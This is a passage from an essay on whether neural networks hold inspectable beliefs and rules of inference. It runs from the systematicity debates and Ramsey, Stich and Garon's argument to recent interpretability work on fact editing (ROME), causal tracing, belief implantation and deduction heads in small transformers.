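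Lormand makes a similar point with a drinks machine adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies. Round coins produce coffee and square ones produce tea; red coins add milk and blue ones don't. A coin's shape and color can't be physically separated, but each has its own effect on the drink. Lormand accepts that such a machine would be systematic without having symbols with parts in the ordinary sense, but he doubts that the method would work for language. A sentence can easily have twenty words, and few objects have twenty properties that vary independently and all affect what happens next.

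The objection therefore fails as a general claim about causes. But the usual caution about probes also applies, since an inspector can recover John from the matrix even if no unit in the network has weights that do so.

Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted an explanation of why thought must be systematic, not just an example of a network that is. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they complain that Smolensky could just as easily wire a network that represents one statement if and only if it also represents "the last of the Mohicans". Chalmers answers that the human brain would not be systematic either if it were wired differently, so the right question is what development reliably produces. This seems a fair reply about minds. Fodor published a further attack on Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), and McLaughlin still held in *Systematicity redux*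 (2009) that connectionists had to meet the challenge. Their complaint matters for inspection because we can't tell whether a system treats similar inferences alike just from knowing that it is a network, so someone has to test it.

### Inference without unpacking

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called a representation concatenative if it literally contains the representations of its parts, as a written sentence does. He called it functionally compositional if general and reliable processes can build it from its parts and recover them. A zip file of a text is functionally compositional, because a program can restore the text exactly even though the words can't be read in the file itself. Smolensky's matrix is also functionally compositional. Van Gelder thought that networks with this kind of structure could explain systematicity without containing any sentence-like symbols.

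Lormand objects that a compressed statement is no use for reasoning until something unpacks it. He imagines clerks who write sentences on blackboards and replace them with arbitrary abbreviations when space runs out. To apply a general rule, such as "if I want something and it is in a container, find the container", a clerk must first expand the abbreviation to see what is in what. Otherwise, the clerks need separate rules for coffee in cups, tools in shops, and so on. If he is right, readable statements have to appear whenever the network draws an inference, which would help someone inspecting its reasoning.

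Chalmers had already built a network that seems not to need unpacking. His 1990 experiment used simple sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". With five choices for each of subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each kind. One network learned to compress them by taking in three words at a time as 39 numbers, passing them through 13 hidden units, and rebuilding the 39 numbers from those 13 activations. For longer structures, such as the passives, it fed a compressed phrase back in as if it were a word. Each sentence was compressed to a code of 13 numbers, from which the network could recover the words.

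A second network then learned to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive form, an operation Chalmers describes as "direct and holistic". Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. The second network could not have done this by memorising pairs, so it must have been sensitive to the structure of the sentences.

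This refutes the claim that structure-sensitive processing requires a written-out "John", but the second network may still have unpacked the compressed sentences internally. Its design would have allowed its 13 hidden units to separate subject, verb and object, and Chalmers's test measured only the output. The compressing network had also seen all 250 sentences during training, including those in the test. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the network generalised poorly when trained on only a sample, and that choosing different codes for the words fixed this.

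The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder test set by Hadley, in which a network must understand "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. Chalmers's experiment did not test this, since a random 75 of his 125 sentences would almost certainly include every name in every position. Later networks did better but still had gaps. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake found that networks trained on simple commands could follow "jump around right" without having seen that phrase, but did very badly on commands longer than those in training. Today's language models recombine names and roles easily, so this part of the challenge is now much weaker, and researchers have begun to find patterns in these models that bind names to roles.

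Compressed codes can be inspected, though with errors. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* summarises experiments in which another network learned to output all the words of a compressed sentence at once. On 50 codes that it had not trained on, it got every word right 81% of the time. Most errors replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb. Such errors would be hard for an inspector to spot, because "the valve drains" looks as much like a line of a proof as "the tank drains".

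### Parts that change with their surroundings

In the worked example, John is always represented by (1, 2), but Smolensky expected the pattern for a concept in a trained network to vary with context. He imagined subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee, which would leave a pattern representing hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave a pattern representing burnt-smelling granules. In his view, the various patterns for coffee share only a family resemblance.

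Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that inference needs more than resemblance. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. Lormand adds that the remainder in the cup example represents a hot brown liquid, not coffee, and that the network would need something further to classify the liquid and the granules as the same stuff.

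Inspectors should take this argument seriously because a pattern that stands for "drains" in stories about tanks may not do so in stories about batteries. A step that looks valid when written out could then rest on two different meanings.

Smolensky also expected rules to describe networks only approximately. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) proposes that a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that from a higher level it can look as if it is applying strict rules, though its behaviour will typically depart from them somewhere. If he is right, an inspector could find a rule that describes a network well and still mispredict the next case.

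### Binding names to roles by timing

Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde took a different approach in 1993 with SHRUTI, a network that draws explicit inferences. It has separate units for things, such as John and Mary, and for roles, such as giver and recipient. It represents a thing filling a role by firing their units at the same time. To represent "John gives Mary a book", the units for John and giver fire together, then those for Mary and recipient, then those for the book and the object given, and the cycle repeats.

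Rules are connections between roles. For the rule that a recipient owns what she is given, one connection runs from recipient to owner and another from the object given to the object owned. The owner unit starts firing in step with the recipient unit, and therefore with the unit for Mary. The network now represents "Mary owns the book". Another rule, that owners can sell what they own, makes the unit for potential seller fire in the same rhythm. The same connections work for any giver, recipient and gift, so the inferences are systematic.

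The time SHRUTI needs grows with the number of steps in the chain, not with the number of rules in the network. Its main limit is that each thing it reasons about needs its own moment in the cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimated from the timing of brain cells that a brain working this way could keep at most about ten things apart.

SHRUTI is far easier to inspect than Smolensky's matrix. Anyone who knows what the units stand for can watch "Mary owns the book" appear before "Mary can sell the book". Cutting the connection from recipient to owner should remove both conclusions. But SHRUTI's designers chose what its units stand for, as in the toy network.

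SHRUTI may merely implement a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue. That would count against connectionism in a dispute about the nature of the mind, but it is no drawback for someone who wants to follow the reasoning.

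## Does a network hold each belief as a separate state?

A trained network stores nearly everything it has learned in its weights. A line of a proof cites the lines it came from, and someone inspecting the network's answer will likewise want to know which of the stored statements it used. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that this question has no answer for a large class of networks.

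### Clouseau and the butler

In their main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, so he may have used only one of them or both. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used, even if nobody ever finds out.

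Ramsey and colleagues call the view behind this assumption propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, roughly meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The view also holds that a belief has a meaning, that it has its effects because of that meaning, and that it can contribute to one inference but not the next.

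The lines of a proof fit this description, and so do the statements stored in most psychological models of memory from before connectionism. In a "semantic network" of the early 1970s, for example, each statement has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can erase one node without changing the others, and can check whether a search through the network reached the node for "cats have paws".

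In their 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues argued that there are no beliefs if the best account of human memory turns out to be a certain kind of network. The network would have to spread its information across its weights and have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular. The account would also have to describe thinking itself, not just the hardware underneath. Beliefs would then be discarded like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, rather than kept like the planets, which astronomers still accepted after finding that Ptolemy had been wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the brain is such a network.

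### Networks A and B

They built an example, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its whole memory consists of 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a fixed number that a unit adds to its total). The input for each statement is 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111.

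Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true statements, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "cats have gills". They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to statements outside the sixteen, and correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

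The network accepted that cats have legs after learning that cats resemble dogs in having fur, paws and fleas. Every answer draws on many weights and several hidden units, and each weight helps to store many statements, so no one part of the network stores "dogs have legs". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether one particular statement played a causal role, even though "dogs have legs" is the obvious candidate.

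One could retrain the network without "dogs have legs" and test whether it still accepts that cats have legs. This would show how training on the statement about dogs affected the answer about cats, but not that the network kept a lasting trace of that statement and used it when answering.

Network B has the same design but was also trained on a seventeenth statement, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this statement would be one more node. Here the weights of the two networks differ in many places, and no group of differences corresponds to the added statement. Training on a few more or a few fewer statements would produce yet another set of weights. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues see nothing they have in common when described as networks. Someone who had learned to interpret one of them would have to start again with the next.

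This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because training normally starts from random weights, and two networks can end up with very different weights even if they learn the same sixteen statements. A better way to find out what "fish have eggs" adds is to look for a change to the finished Network A that adds this statement and disturbs nothing else. Comparing weights can also miss what networks have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who found strongly similar activation patterns in networks with different structures that had learned the same task.

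### Where else the beliefs might be

A word processor may scatter a document's sentences across a computer's memory. Someone looking at the raw memory would struggle to find a given sentence, but a person who knew the addressing scheme could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Network A may have a hidden scheme of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule it out and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they think critics must show that such a scheme is likely, which was a fair demand in 1990, when hardly anyone had looked for one.

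Other critics suggested that a belief is a pattern of activation in the hidden units. In Network A, the pattern for "dogs have fur" is 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other statement has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. A network, however, has the pattern for a statement only while processing it, and has only one pattern at a time.

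A language model keeps a separate state for every token of its text, so the point about one pattern at a time matters less for it. If the prompt lists Clouseau's beliefs in separate sentences, each sentence has its own activations. A researcher can block attention to the sentence about the hotel and see whether the verdict on the butler changes. The block has to start early, because later tokens may otherwise have already picked up the information. Information the model learned in training is harder to isolate because it has no position in the text.

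So critics proposed that the network's beliefs are dispositions. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is always disposed to produce the dogs-have-fur pattern when someone enters that statement. Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, placing a network's inactive beliefs in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but they can't see how one disposition could help to produce an answer while another stayed idle, since the same weights underlie both. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, nobody could say that he had used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel.

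### Two facts in four weights

This last reply is wrong for some networks. It assumes that if the units and connections encoding one statement are active, then every statement they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a small network as a counterexample to this assumption. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple distributed network that lets one add or delete a single representation.

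Smolensky's arithmetic gives an even smaller example. The four numbers in the matrix for "John loves Mary", with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), can also be the weights between two input units and two output units. The input (0.6, 0.8) now stands for dogs and (0.8, −0.6) for fish, while the output (1, 2) stands for fur and (3, 1) for scales. The same multiplication as before takes dogs to fur and fish to scales.

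These weights are the sum of a table for dogs, with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), and a table for fish, with the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Every weight helps to store both facts, and the network uses all four weights for every answer. But when the input is dogs, the table for fish contributes

2.4 × 0.6 + (−1.8) × 0.8 = 0

0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0

So it does make sense to ask whether the fact about fish played a role, and the answer is that it didn't.

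We can also change one fact and keep the other. Suppose we want the output for dogs to be feathers, with the pattern (2, 1). This differs from the old output by (1, −1). Multiplying this difference by the pattern for dogs and adding the result to the matrix gives the rows (3.6, −0.2) and (1.4, 0.2). The output for fish is still exactly (3, 1). A comparison of the old and new matrices would show that all four weights differ, as with Networks A and B, although only one fact has changed.

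The example works perfectly because the two input patterns are at right angles and there are no hidden units. Network A's codes overlap, and it must pass sixteen statements through four hidden units, so its facts may well interfere with one another. A defender of the 1990 argument could also say that the four weights are not distributed in the intended sense, since each fact has its own table. But then showing that a network is distributed in that sense requires checking whether its facts have separate tables, as well as observing that every weight serves many facts.

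### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for that belief. In his view, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

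Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies with an example about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion about the butler from his belief about the train, without thinking of the hotel. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not the cause.

Language models raise the same difficulty in practice. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers in a model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. A component may therefore have helped produce an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers can check for this by comparing the later layer's contribution with and without the earlier layer switched off. If the belief about the hotel affects the verdict only after the belief about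 the train is removed, the belief about the train was responsible for the original verdict. This comparison answers Stich's objection only where researchers can tell the two beliefs' contributions apart.

### Does common sense need separate states?

Most philosophers who replied to the 1990 paper wanted to defend the view that beliefs exist rather than to make networks readable. Egan reconstructs the argument in four steps.

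1. The network has no discrete parts that stand for single statements.
2. So the representation of a single statement plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense says that single beliefs do play causal roles.
4. So if the mind is such a network, common sense is wrong.

Egan accepts step 1 for many networks but denies that step 2 follows, because a representation could have effects without being a discrete part. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if its underlying chemistry has no clear boundary. The comparison is unfortunate, because biologists had in the 1950s traced the disease to a single changed amino acid, but the example of two facts in four weights supports her point without it.

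Egan also notes that beliefs rarely come and go alone. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something. Symbol-processing models don't store every belief separately either, because there are too many. They store some and derive the rest. Logic programs do this too, so if an engineer deletes "the tank drains" but leaves the fact about the valve and the rule in place, the program will derive it again.

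Others questioned what common sense assumes about beliefs. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, thinks it treats them as partly dependent on one another. Botterill and Carruthers (1999), in *The Philosophy of Psychology*, accept the Clouseau example and agree that inference is a causal process, but they hold that a kind of state can be real because of what it does, whatever it is made of. An aerofoil, for example, has to be rigid and the right shape, but its material doesn't matter.

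Bogdan argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that no discovery about networks can refute common sense if it requires only that some mechanism produces beliefs. Requiring a particular mechanism, he argues, would go beyond what ordinary people are committed to. Stich himself soon came to suspect that the claim that beliefs don't exist is neither true nor false.

These seem to me good reasons to keep thinking that beliefs exist, but they are little help to someone inspecting a network. If Egan is right, a belief about the hotel could be real and affect what the network does even if nobody could identify it from the weights.

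Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge develops a 1981 example by Gareth Evans, a language with ten names and ten predicates and therefore a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has a single state for each name and each predicate. Both understand all hundred sentences, but if the second speaker forgets what "John" means, he stops understanding ten sentences at once, and relearning the name brings back all ten. For Davies, people know a rule tacitly if one causal state explains all the cases that fall under it.

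Davies also argued that a thinker must have this sort of causal structure, which would make typical networks a threat to our picture of ourselves. Bogdan replies that we can conceive of a thinker who mostly does without it and imitates it for tasks such as logic. Whoever is right, Davies's criterion suggests an experiment that also works for distributed networks, which is to change one thing and see what else changes.

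### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 1990, critics doubted that networks like A would ever scale up to a few thousand statements. Language models have since passed that scale, and researchers now have networks worth searching for hidden codes. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights.

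Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally predicts "Seattle". Meng and colleagues then added random noise to the input patterns for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the normal activations at one token in one layer. The effect of that state is

P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

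Meng and colleagues repeated this for every token and layer, and for about a thousand facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the most effective single state recovered 8.7 of those points. That state was in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Space Needle"). The multilayer perceptrons accounted for much more of the effect there than attention did. They concluded that these perceptrons work as a memory that takes the subject as input and returns facts about it.

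They then used that memory to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Their editing method, ROME, does to one matrix in a perceptron what the example above did to four weights:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ.

Here k is the pattern that reaches the matrix at "Eiffel Tower", and v is an output that makes the model answer "Rome". In the small example, u was k, the pattern for dogs. In a real model, the patterns for different subjects overlap, so u is a version of k corrected to limit the edit's effect on other subjects. The matrix has about ten million weights. After such edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in about 96% of tests with reworded prompts, while its answers about similar subjects changed only slightly.

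This comes close to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument, but the edited item is not quite a statement, because the edit changes the model's answers about the tower and not necessarily its answers about Rome. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found a similar asymmetry in ordinary training. Models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" usually couldn't answer when given B and asked for A, whereas a logic program can answer both questions from one line.

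It is also doubtful that tracing finds where the model keeps the fact. If it did, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model. Edit success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but once the layer was known, the tracing results for a particular fact added almost nothing to predictions of success. In the most favourable version of the task, they explained about a further 3% of the variation. Hase and colleagues could often rewrite a fact in layers where tracing had found little effect.

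Every layer of a transformer adds to a running state, so an edit can make the model output "Rome" by outweighing "Paris" instead of replacing it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited weights, or that the edit removed it.

### What an edit fails to change

Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also say that it was in Italy. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models' answers show this consistency, using questions that combine an edited fact with others. For example, they changed who leads a country and then asked about the leader's spouse. After being edited with ROME, GPT-J gave the right new answer to about 90% of direct questions but only about 8% of combined ones. Before editing, it had answered about 43% of the combined questions correctly.

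Common sense allows for some of this. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a person can believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. Hase and colleagues also noted in a later paper that it isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If the tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there. But people are only occasionally absent-minded, and a drop from 43% to 8% is too large to be an occasional lapse. By Davies's criterion, the edit has changed how the model answers one kind of question, not a state it uses to reason about the tower in general.

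Some of the success on direct questions was also an artefact of the testing method. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the usual tests fed the correct words to the model as it produced its answer. Under more realistic conditions, the success rate of editing methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit.

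Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant. They checked whether a model used the new fact in estimates several steps removed from it, whether it stuck to the fact when challenged, and whether probes could tell the implanted fact from ones the model had learned normally. Further training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often produced deep belief, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could tell them apart from normally learned ones. Stating the fact in the prompt did not produce deep belief, and neither did editing selected matrices with a more recent method than ROME.

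Researchers can give a model one new belief that behaves much like its old ones, which is part of what propositional modularity requires. But the method that does this best lets training determine which weights change, and nobody can locate the new belief in the weights as they can with the single table that ROME edits. On this point, Ramsey and colleagues' description of how networks store beliefs has held up better than their argument for it.

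Their assumption that hidden units don't represent anything in particular has held up less well, given the measurements by Tigges and colleagues. But even if units do represent single concepts, that would not answer Clouseau's question.

An engineer can also build in some separation from the start. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots that uses only a few slots at a time. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as much as it did when training changed every weight, but its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11% instead of 89%. An inspector can see which slots the model used for an answer, although the slots are not sentences and one fact may use several of them.

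## Can rules of inference be found in small networks trained on logic?

A proof needs rules as well as facts, and a network that has learned to reason must store its rules in the same weights as everything else. A small network trained only on logic is a good place to look for them, because the researcher knows the rules in advance.

In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), Bechtel traces his experiments with small networks trained on logic to an elementary logic course he taught. His students kept confusing modus ponens with affirming the consequent, the invalid inference from "if A, then B" and B to A. Explaining the difference in lectures was not enough. In computer exercises, students often began by writing out templates of the argument forms and matching each problem against them, but after a lot of practice most no longer needed the templates. Bechtel concluded that they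 had learned to recognise patterns, which networks do well.

### Symbols on paper, patterns in the head

Bechtel is willing to grant Fodor and Pylyshyn that systematic reasoning depends on symbols with parts, but he thinks the symbols can be outside the mind. Someone who multiplies 343 by 822 on paper never has to hold the whole problem in their head. They recall that 2 times 3 is 6, write down the 6, and go on to 2 times 4. In terms of a Turing machine, the paper is the tape, and the mind need only be the part that reads and writes. (Bechtel even counts silent inner speech as external, since the mind produces it and then responds to it.)

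To test this, he trained a network to write short proofs one line at a time. Its input had room for eight lines: the desired conclusion, three premises, and four lines that filled up as the proof went on. Each line took 13 units, which encoded up to two letters, their negations, and a connective. The network had 20 hidden units and 13 output units, which encoded the next line. One of the 14 proof patterns starts from "A or B", "if B, then C" and "not A", and derives first B, then C, then "C or D".

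Bechtel trained the network on 756 proofs and tested it on 252 others, which followed the same patterns with the letters assigned differently. The network got 767 of 936 lines right, or about 82%. Every mistake was a wrong, missing or extra letter, and none involved a negation or a connective. A later version with 40 hidden units got 79% of the lines right on six proof patterns that were new to it.

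These scores are for single lines. Bechtel supplied the correct line after every step, whatever the network had produced, so a mistake could not affect the rest of the proof. If the mistakes had been distributed randomly, about half of the 252 proofs would have contained at least one.

The network's mistakes came in clusters. In two groups of test problems, four of the patterns had D as the first line to derive, and the network got that line wrong in 14 of 24 cases. All the mistakes occurred in two of the three orders in which Bechtel presented the premises. He takes this consistency as a sign that the network had learned patterns of inference, some of them incorrectly. He may be right, but a rule of inference works the same way regardless of the order of the premises or the letters they contain. Bechtel himself doubted that the network could have handled a fifth letter.

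The philosopher John Nolt had a more basic objection to an early version of the experiment, which used six patterns and always gave the premises in the same order. He found three principles that solved all the problems without logic, using only the positions of the statements. Bechtel responded by adding patterns and varying the order. He thought it unlikely that the improved network relied on such principles, but he did not analyse its weights because he expected that to be quite difficult. He also warned that looking inside the network for equivalents of symbolic operations "could keep us from noticing what is most worth seeing".

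So an inspector of Bechtel's network could read every intermediate conclusion, because each one was written out, but not the process that produced it.

### Ten units and 576 arguments

The following year, another group analyzed the inner workings of a network trained on logic. They used an earlier task that Bechtel had devised with Adele Abrahamsen, in which a network receives a complete argument and must classify its type and validity. The arguments use three connectives.

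| Connective | A valid form | Its invalid counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| If...then | If A then B; A; so B | If A then B; B; so A |
| Or | A or B; not A; so B | A or B; A; so not B |
| Not both | Not both A and B; A; so not B | Not both A and B; not A; so B |

Each connective has a second valid form with its own counterpart, which makes 12 forms. The letters come from A, B, C and D, with or without a negation, so there are eight choices for the first place and six for the second. That gives 48 arguments per form and 576 in all. After training on 384 of these, Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network, with two layers of ten hidden units, was right about 161 of the other 192.

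Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained a network with 14 input units, a single layer of ten hidden units, and three output units. They used "value units", which respond most strongly to one particular total:

activation = exp(−π(total − μ)²).

If μ is 0, a total of 0 gives an activation of 1, a total of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a total of 1 gives 0.04. Negative totals give the same activations as positive totals of the same size, so the unit switches off when its input is either too high or too low.

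This made the network easier to interpret. After training, the researchers ran all 576 arguments through it and plotted the activations of each hidden unit. The points fell into separate bands instead of spreading out evenly. *Mind, Body, World* (Dawson, 2013) explains this geometrically. All inputs that send a value unit the same total signal produce the same activation, so their points fall together.

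The researchers then looked for features that the arguments in each band had in common. A feature could be an input unit that had the same value throughout the band, or two input units that always agreed or always disagreed. Anyone who repeats this procedure on the same bands will get the same list of features, so the method depends less on the interpreter than labelling units by eye does.

In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, Berkeley presents hidden unit 8 as the clearest case. Its activations fall into three bands of exactly 192 arguments each, one for each connective. The mean activation is 0.03 for "or" arguments, 0.11 for "if...then" arguments and 0.82 for "not both" arguments. Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector. Two of the input units already encode the connective, so this is less of a discovery than it sounds, but it does show that the information reaches the hidden layer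 in a form an observer can read off a single unit.

Most of the hidden units were harder to label. Unit 3's activation was close to zero for 456 arguments that had no common property. It was near 0.99 for 86 arguments, such as "A or B; not B; so A", in which the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion and the second letter reappeared in the second premise. A third band of activation values contained only 12 arguments, all using "or", which met the same two conditions and several more.

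### The network's modus ponens

Each argument puts each of the ten hidden units into one of that unit's bands, which gives the argument a pattern of ten bands. All valid modus ponens arguments had the same pattern. By combining the properties of those ten bands, the researchers could write down the conditions the network was sensitive to and compare them with the textbook rule.

| Condition | Textbook | Network |
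|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if...then" | yes | yes |
| The "if" part and the second premise have the same letter | yes | yes |
| The "then" part and the conclusion have the same letter | yes | yes |
| The "if" part and the second premise are both negated or both not | yes | yes |
| The "then" part and the conclusion are both negated or both not | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the limited training set. For arguments that start with "if A then B" and have A or "not A" as the second premise, the set contains the valid "A; so B" and the invalid "not A; so not B", but never "A; so not B". Once the network has checked the second premise for a negation, checking the conclusion provides no further information, so training didn't require it.

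A system that used only the four conditions would accept this argument: the valve is open; if the valve is open, the tank drains; therefore, the tank does not drain. Berkeley calls the difference minor, but I think it matters more, because without the missing condition, the rule can derive the opposite of the right conclusion. Still, the analysis showed exactly where the network's rule fell short, which its score on the 576 arguments could not have shown.

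The other four conditions are less clearly evidence of a rule. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley points out that we can know in advance some of what such a network must detect. If the arguments use several connectives, no system can sort the valid from the invalid without taking the connective into account. He also speculates that the traditional rules may be the only way to determine validity. But if any successful system has to be sensitive to these properties, finding that a network is sensitive to them shows that it succeeds and not much about how it does so.

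Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) took up the debate with Fodor and Pylyshyn in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*. They argued that even when a network's internal structure looks very classical, the resulting theory can be more than an account of how a symbol system runs on network hardware.

### What the bands mean, and to whom

Berkeley later suggested that the bands might count as symbols, at least if a symbol is any pattern that stands for something. This would make networks and symbol systems more alike than either side had supposed. Michael Dawson, who had worked with him on the logic network, disagreed.

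In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) based their objection on a network that answers questions about family trees, such as "who is Victoria's father?". All six of its hidden units have clear bands, but most of the bands stand for large, mixed groups of people. For the question about Victoria, one band covers everyone who is not an aunt or an uncle, another covers all the males, and two more cover stranger collections of relatives. The answer is the only position in the tree that belongs to all four groups. The network finds it by adding numbers, without looking up a symbol for Victoria's father.

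Two other units in the network look more like symbols, since their bands stand for particular families. But according to Piercey and Dawson, the network needs both units to name a family. If one were removed, the other would not produce "family 5", even though it has a band that an observer would label "family 5".

In 2001 Dawson and Piercey tried to show that the same was true of the logic network by damaging it. They concluded, among other things, that a band can have a different meaning for an observer than for the network's output units. Berkeley repeated the experiments and found that the effects depended on a threshold Dawson and Piercey had chosen. With a threshold much closer to the original one, the significant effects disappeared.

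Berkeley's reply removes the experimental evidence, but the distinction still seems right to me. An observer can match unit 8's three bands to three connectives, but an output unit receives only 0.03 for "or", 0.11 for "if...then" or 0.82 for "not both", multiplied by a weight. The gap between "or" and "if...then" is about a ninth of the gap between "if...then" and "not both", so unless the rest of the network responds to that small difference, the signal is closer to "not both" versus the other two. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the connection.

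In the later book *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson still describes the rules in the logic network as very classical, but says the analysis worked because the network's bands happened to have local meanings. In other networks, meaning is spread across the bands of several units. Some networks of value units have no bands, while some networks of ordinary units do.

Everyone in this dispute could see all ten units, all the weights and all 576 inputs, but they still disagreed about what the network was doing. The network also had little to do, since it received the conclusion as part of its input and judged a single step without deriving anything. Its one hidden layer left little room for a chain of intermediate conclusions.

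### Climbing a tree backwards

Researchers can study several steps at once in small transformers. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained one with six layers, each with a single attention head, to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists a tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write out the path from the root to the goal. If we read a connection from A to B as "if A, then B", this amounts to starting from the root and applying modus ponens until the model reaches the goal. The model found the correct path in more than 99% of trees it had not seen in training.

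Suppose that A leads to B and C, that B leads to D and E, and that D leads to F and G. The root is A and the goal is F. The model's first task is to choose between B and C, and nothing about A itself shows which is right. A sensible method is to start from F and work backwards, as MYCIN did with its medical goals. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model does this in stages:

1. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection. The token for D, for example, now also carries the information that D comes from B.
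2. At the last token, where the model has to choose, the next layer looks for the connection that ends in F and copies in its starting point, D.
3. The layer after that looks for the connection that ends in D and copies in B.
4. B comes directly from A, where the path currently ends, so the model outputs B.

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe these "deduction heads" as climbing one level of the tree per layer. The model has only six layers, and some paths are longer than that. To handle longer paths, it also climbs other parts of the tree in parallel. It uses as working memory those tokens elsewhere in the input whose own content is no longer needed. Later layers then join these partial paths to the main one. If this isn't enough, the model looks one step ahead and favours children of the current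 node that are not dead ends.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with probes and interventions. One kind of intervention replaced a component's output with its output for a different tree, chosen so that the difference should not matter if the account was right. For example, a head that has climbed two levels from the goal should not depend on how the rest of the tree is arranged. If the model's predictions had changed a great deal, the account would have been wrong or incomplete, but the results supported it.

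Of the networks discussed so far, this one comes closest to a proof. It reaches the intermediate conclusions D and B in that order, and each has an identifiable place in the computation. The model writes the path from premise to conclusion, as A, B, D, F, but it chose B by working backward from F. The written path is a correct justification, but it runs in the opposite direction to the computation.

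The model also has two ways of finding the next node, and its output does not show which one it used. It can derive the node from the connections if the backward chain reaches far enough, or it can make a good guess by avoiding dead ends.

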